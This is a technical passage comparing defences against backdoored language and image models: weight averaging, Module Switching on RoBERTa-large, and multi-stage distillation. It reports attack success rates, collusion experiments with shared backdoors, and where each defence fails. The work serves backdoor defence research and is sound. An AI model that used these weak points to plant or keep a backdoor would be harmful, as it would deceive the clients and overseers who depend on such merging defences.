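Suppose a backdoor has shifted a weight by 0.4 in one model but not in the other. Averaging the two models reduces the shift to 0.2, which may be too small for the trigger to work. If both models have the same shift, the average is still 0.4. More generally, if k of n models contain the same shift, the merged model keeps k/n of it.

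The models need the same architecture and, in practice, a common pre-trained starting point. Without that starting point, there may be a high loss barrier between them, and their average may do no better than guessing. This requirement conflicts with the advice to guard against collusion by using models with separate starting points. A backdoor in the common base model is also present in all the models and survives averaging.

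*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging a backdoored model with another model weakened the backdoor considerably but left it usable. The tests used the language model RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned for the sentiment task SST-2. A backdoor triggered by rare words had an attack success rate of 100 percent before averaging, 39.3 percent after averaging with a clean model, and between 56 and 74 percent after averaging with a model that had a different backdoor.

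### Module Switching

Module Switching, the method of Li, Arora and colleagues, builds the new network by taking each module from one of the models, without averaging. Each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers has six modules, four for relating words to one another and two for further processing, so there are 144 modules to assign. The idea is that a backdoor depends on several modules working together. Replacing one of them with a module from another model may stop the trigger from working, while the normal task survives because all the models have learned it.

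A search program chooses which model supplies each module. It penalises arrangements in which connected modules come from the same model, and it favours an even and varied mix. The search took 2.6 hours for two models and 4.3 hours for four on a desktop processor, and the client can reuse the resulting assignment for every model with the same architecture. The client can apply the assignment in different ways, for instance by swapping the two models, and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the candidates.

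With a clean model and the rare-word backdoor, switching reduced the ASR to 12.2 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for averaging. Switching was usually better with pairs of differently backdoored models too, but for one pair the average ASR was 52.9 percent with switching and 51.1 percent with averaging. When Li, Arora and colleagues poisoned only 1 percent of the training data instead of 20 percent, averaging also did better on one of three pairs.

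### Merging models that share a backdoor

The collusion experiment used four versions of RoBERTa-large in two pairs, with the same backdoor in both models of a pair. One pair always had the rare-word trigger (BadNet), and the other pair's trigger was an inserted sentence (InsertSent), substituted synonyms (LWS) or an unusual sentence structure (Hidden Killer). Before merging, all four backdoors had ASRs of at least 96.5 percent.

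| Four merged models | Averaging: ASR of first / second backdoor | Switching: ASR of first / second backdoor | Average ASR: averaging / switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 BadNet, 2 InsertSent | 56.3% / 7.4% | 32.0% / 9.1% | 31.9% / 20.5% |
| 2 BadNet, 2 LWS | 74.0% / 50.3% | 51.1% / 60.3% | 62.2% / 55.7% |
| 2 BadNet, 2 Hidden Killer | 63.9% / 29.0% | 42.4% / 24.2% | 46.4% / 33.3% |

Accuracy on clean sentences stayed between 95.7 and 96.7 percent. Switching had the lower average ASR in all three combinations, by 6.5 to 13.1 percentage points. It weakened the BadNet backdoor every time, but the InsertSent and LWS backdoors worked better after switching than after averaging. The ICLR 2026 abstract claims "superior robustness" for this setting. The averages support that claim, but a defence that leaves an ASR of 55.7 percent is hardly successful.

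Averaging gives the same ASRs, to the last decimal, as merging just one model of each kind. This would happen if each pair consisted of two copies of the same model, because (A + A + B + B) / 4 equals (A + B) / 2. If two providers had trained their models separately on the same poisoned data, the ASRs would normally differ at least slightly. The experiment therefore probably tested copies, as RTTD's collusion test did.

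Copies also cause a problem for switching. The search treats them as different models, so it may connect modules from two copies, which leaves the backdoor's chain intact. If each module were always connected to one from a different model, chosen evenly among the other three, a third of the connections would join two copies. This might explain why the combination with LWS had an average ASR of 55.7 percent with four models but 40.4 percent with one model of each kind. In the other two combinations, the number of models made little difference.

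No experiment covered the worst case, in which all the models have the same backdoor. If the models are exact copies, averaging and switching both reproduce the backdoored model. If they were trained separately, switching might still help if the backdoor depends on different modules in each. Li, Arora and colleagues merged two models with the same rare-word trigger but opposite targets. Switching reduced the average ASR to 27.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for averaging. But these two backdoors worked against each other, so the result doesn't show how well either method would work against colluders whose backdoors have the same target.

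### Training a new model on the suspects' outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more existing models, the teachers. In Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, the client has seven models from different providers and a small clean dataset. It averages the seven models' logits on the clean images and trains an intermediate model with

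total error = α × difference from the averaged outputs + (1 − α) × error on the true labels

It then trains a smaller student on the intermediate model's outputs in the same way.

All seven teachers in the experiment had backdoors with the same target class. Each had its own trigger, although three of the CIFAR-10 triggers were about 75 percent similar. The clean dataset had about 4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 4,800 for MNIST. The table compares distillation with two ways of using the seven models directly.

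| Method | MNIST: ASR / clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged outputs of the seven models | 17.2% / 99.5% | 12.0% / 83.9% |
| Majority vote of the seven models | 5.6% / 99.5% | 5.1% / 83.1% |
| Intermediate model | 0.1% / 98.9% | 2.6% / 68.6% |
| Final student | 0.1% / 98.9% | 5.4% / 66.8% |

Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the final student was no safer than a majority vote and was 16 percentage points less accurate. The vote was already close on both measures to a model trained only on clean data, which had an attack success rate of 2.9 percent and an accuracy of 85.3 percent. Heydari and colleagues suggest that a larger clean dataset would improve the student's accuracy, but a client with plenty of trusted data and computing power needs the suspect models less.

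If most of the seven models share a backdoor, a vote fails, but distillation might still work because the student trains only on clean images and is never exposed to the teachers' responses to the trigger. Heydari and colleagues cite earlier work that used distillation to obtain a clean student from a single poisoned teacher. However, they did not test seven teachers with the same trigger. They also did not train a model on the clean images and labels alone, so it is unclear how much the teachers contributed to the result.

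Subliminal learning is a reason for caution because it also works through unrelated data, though nobody seems to have tested whether it can pass a backdoor to a student. The method also depends on the small dataset being clean. If it contains poisoned examples, the student can learn the backdoor from their labels, and if the teachers share that backdoor, their averaged outputs will reinforce it.
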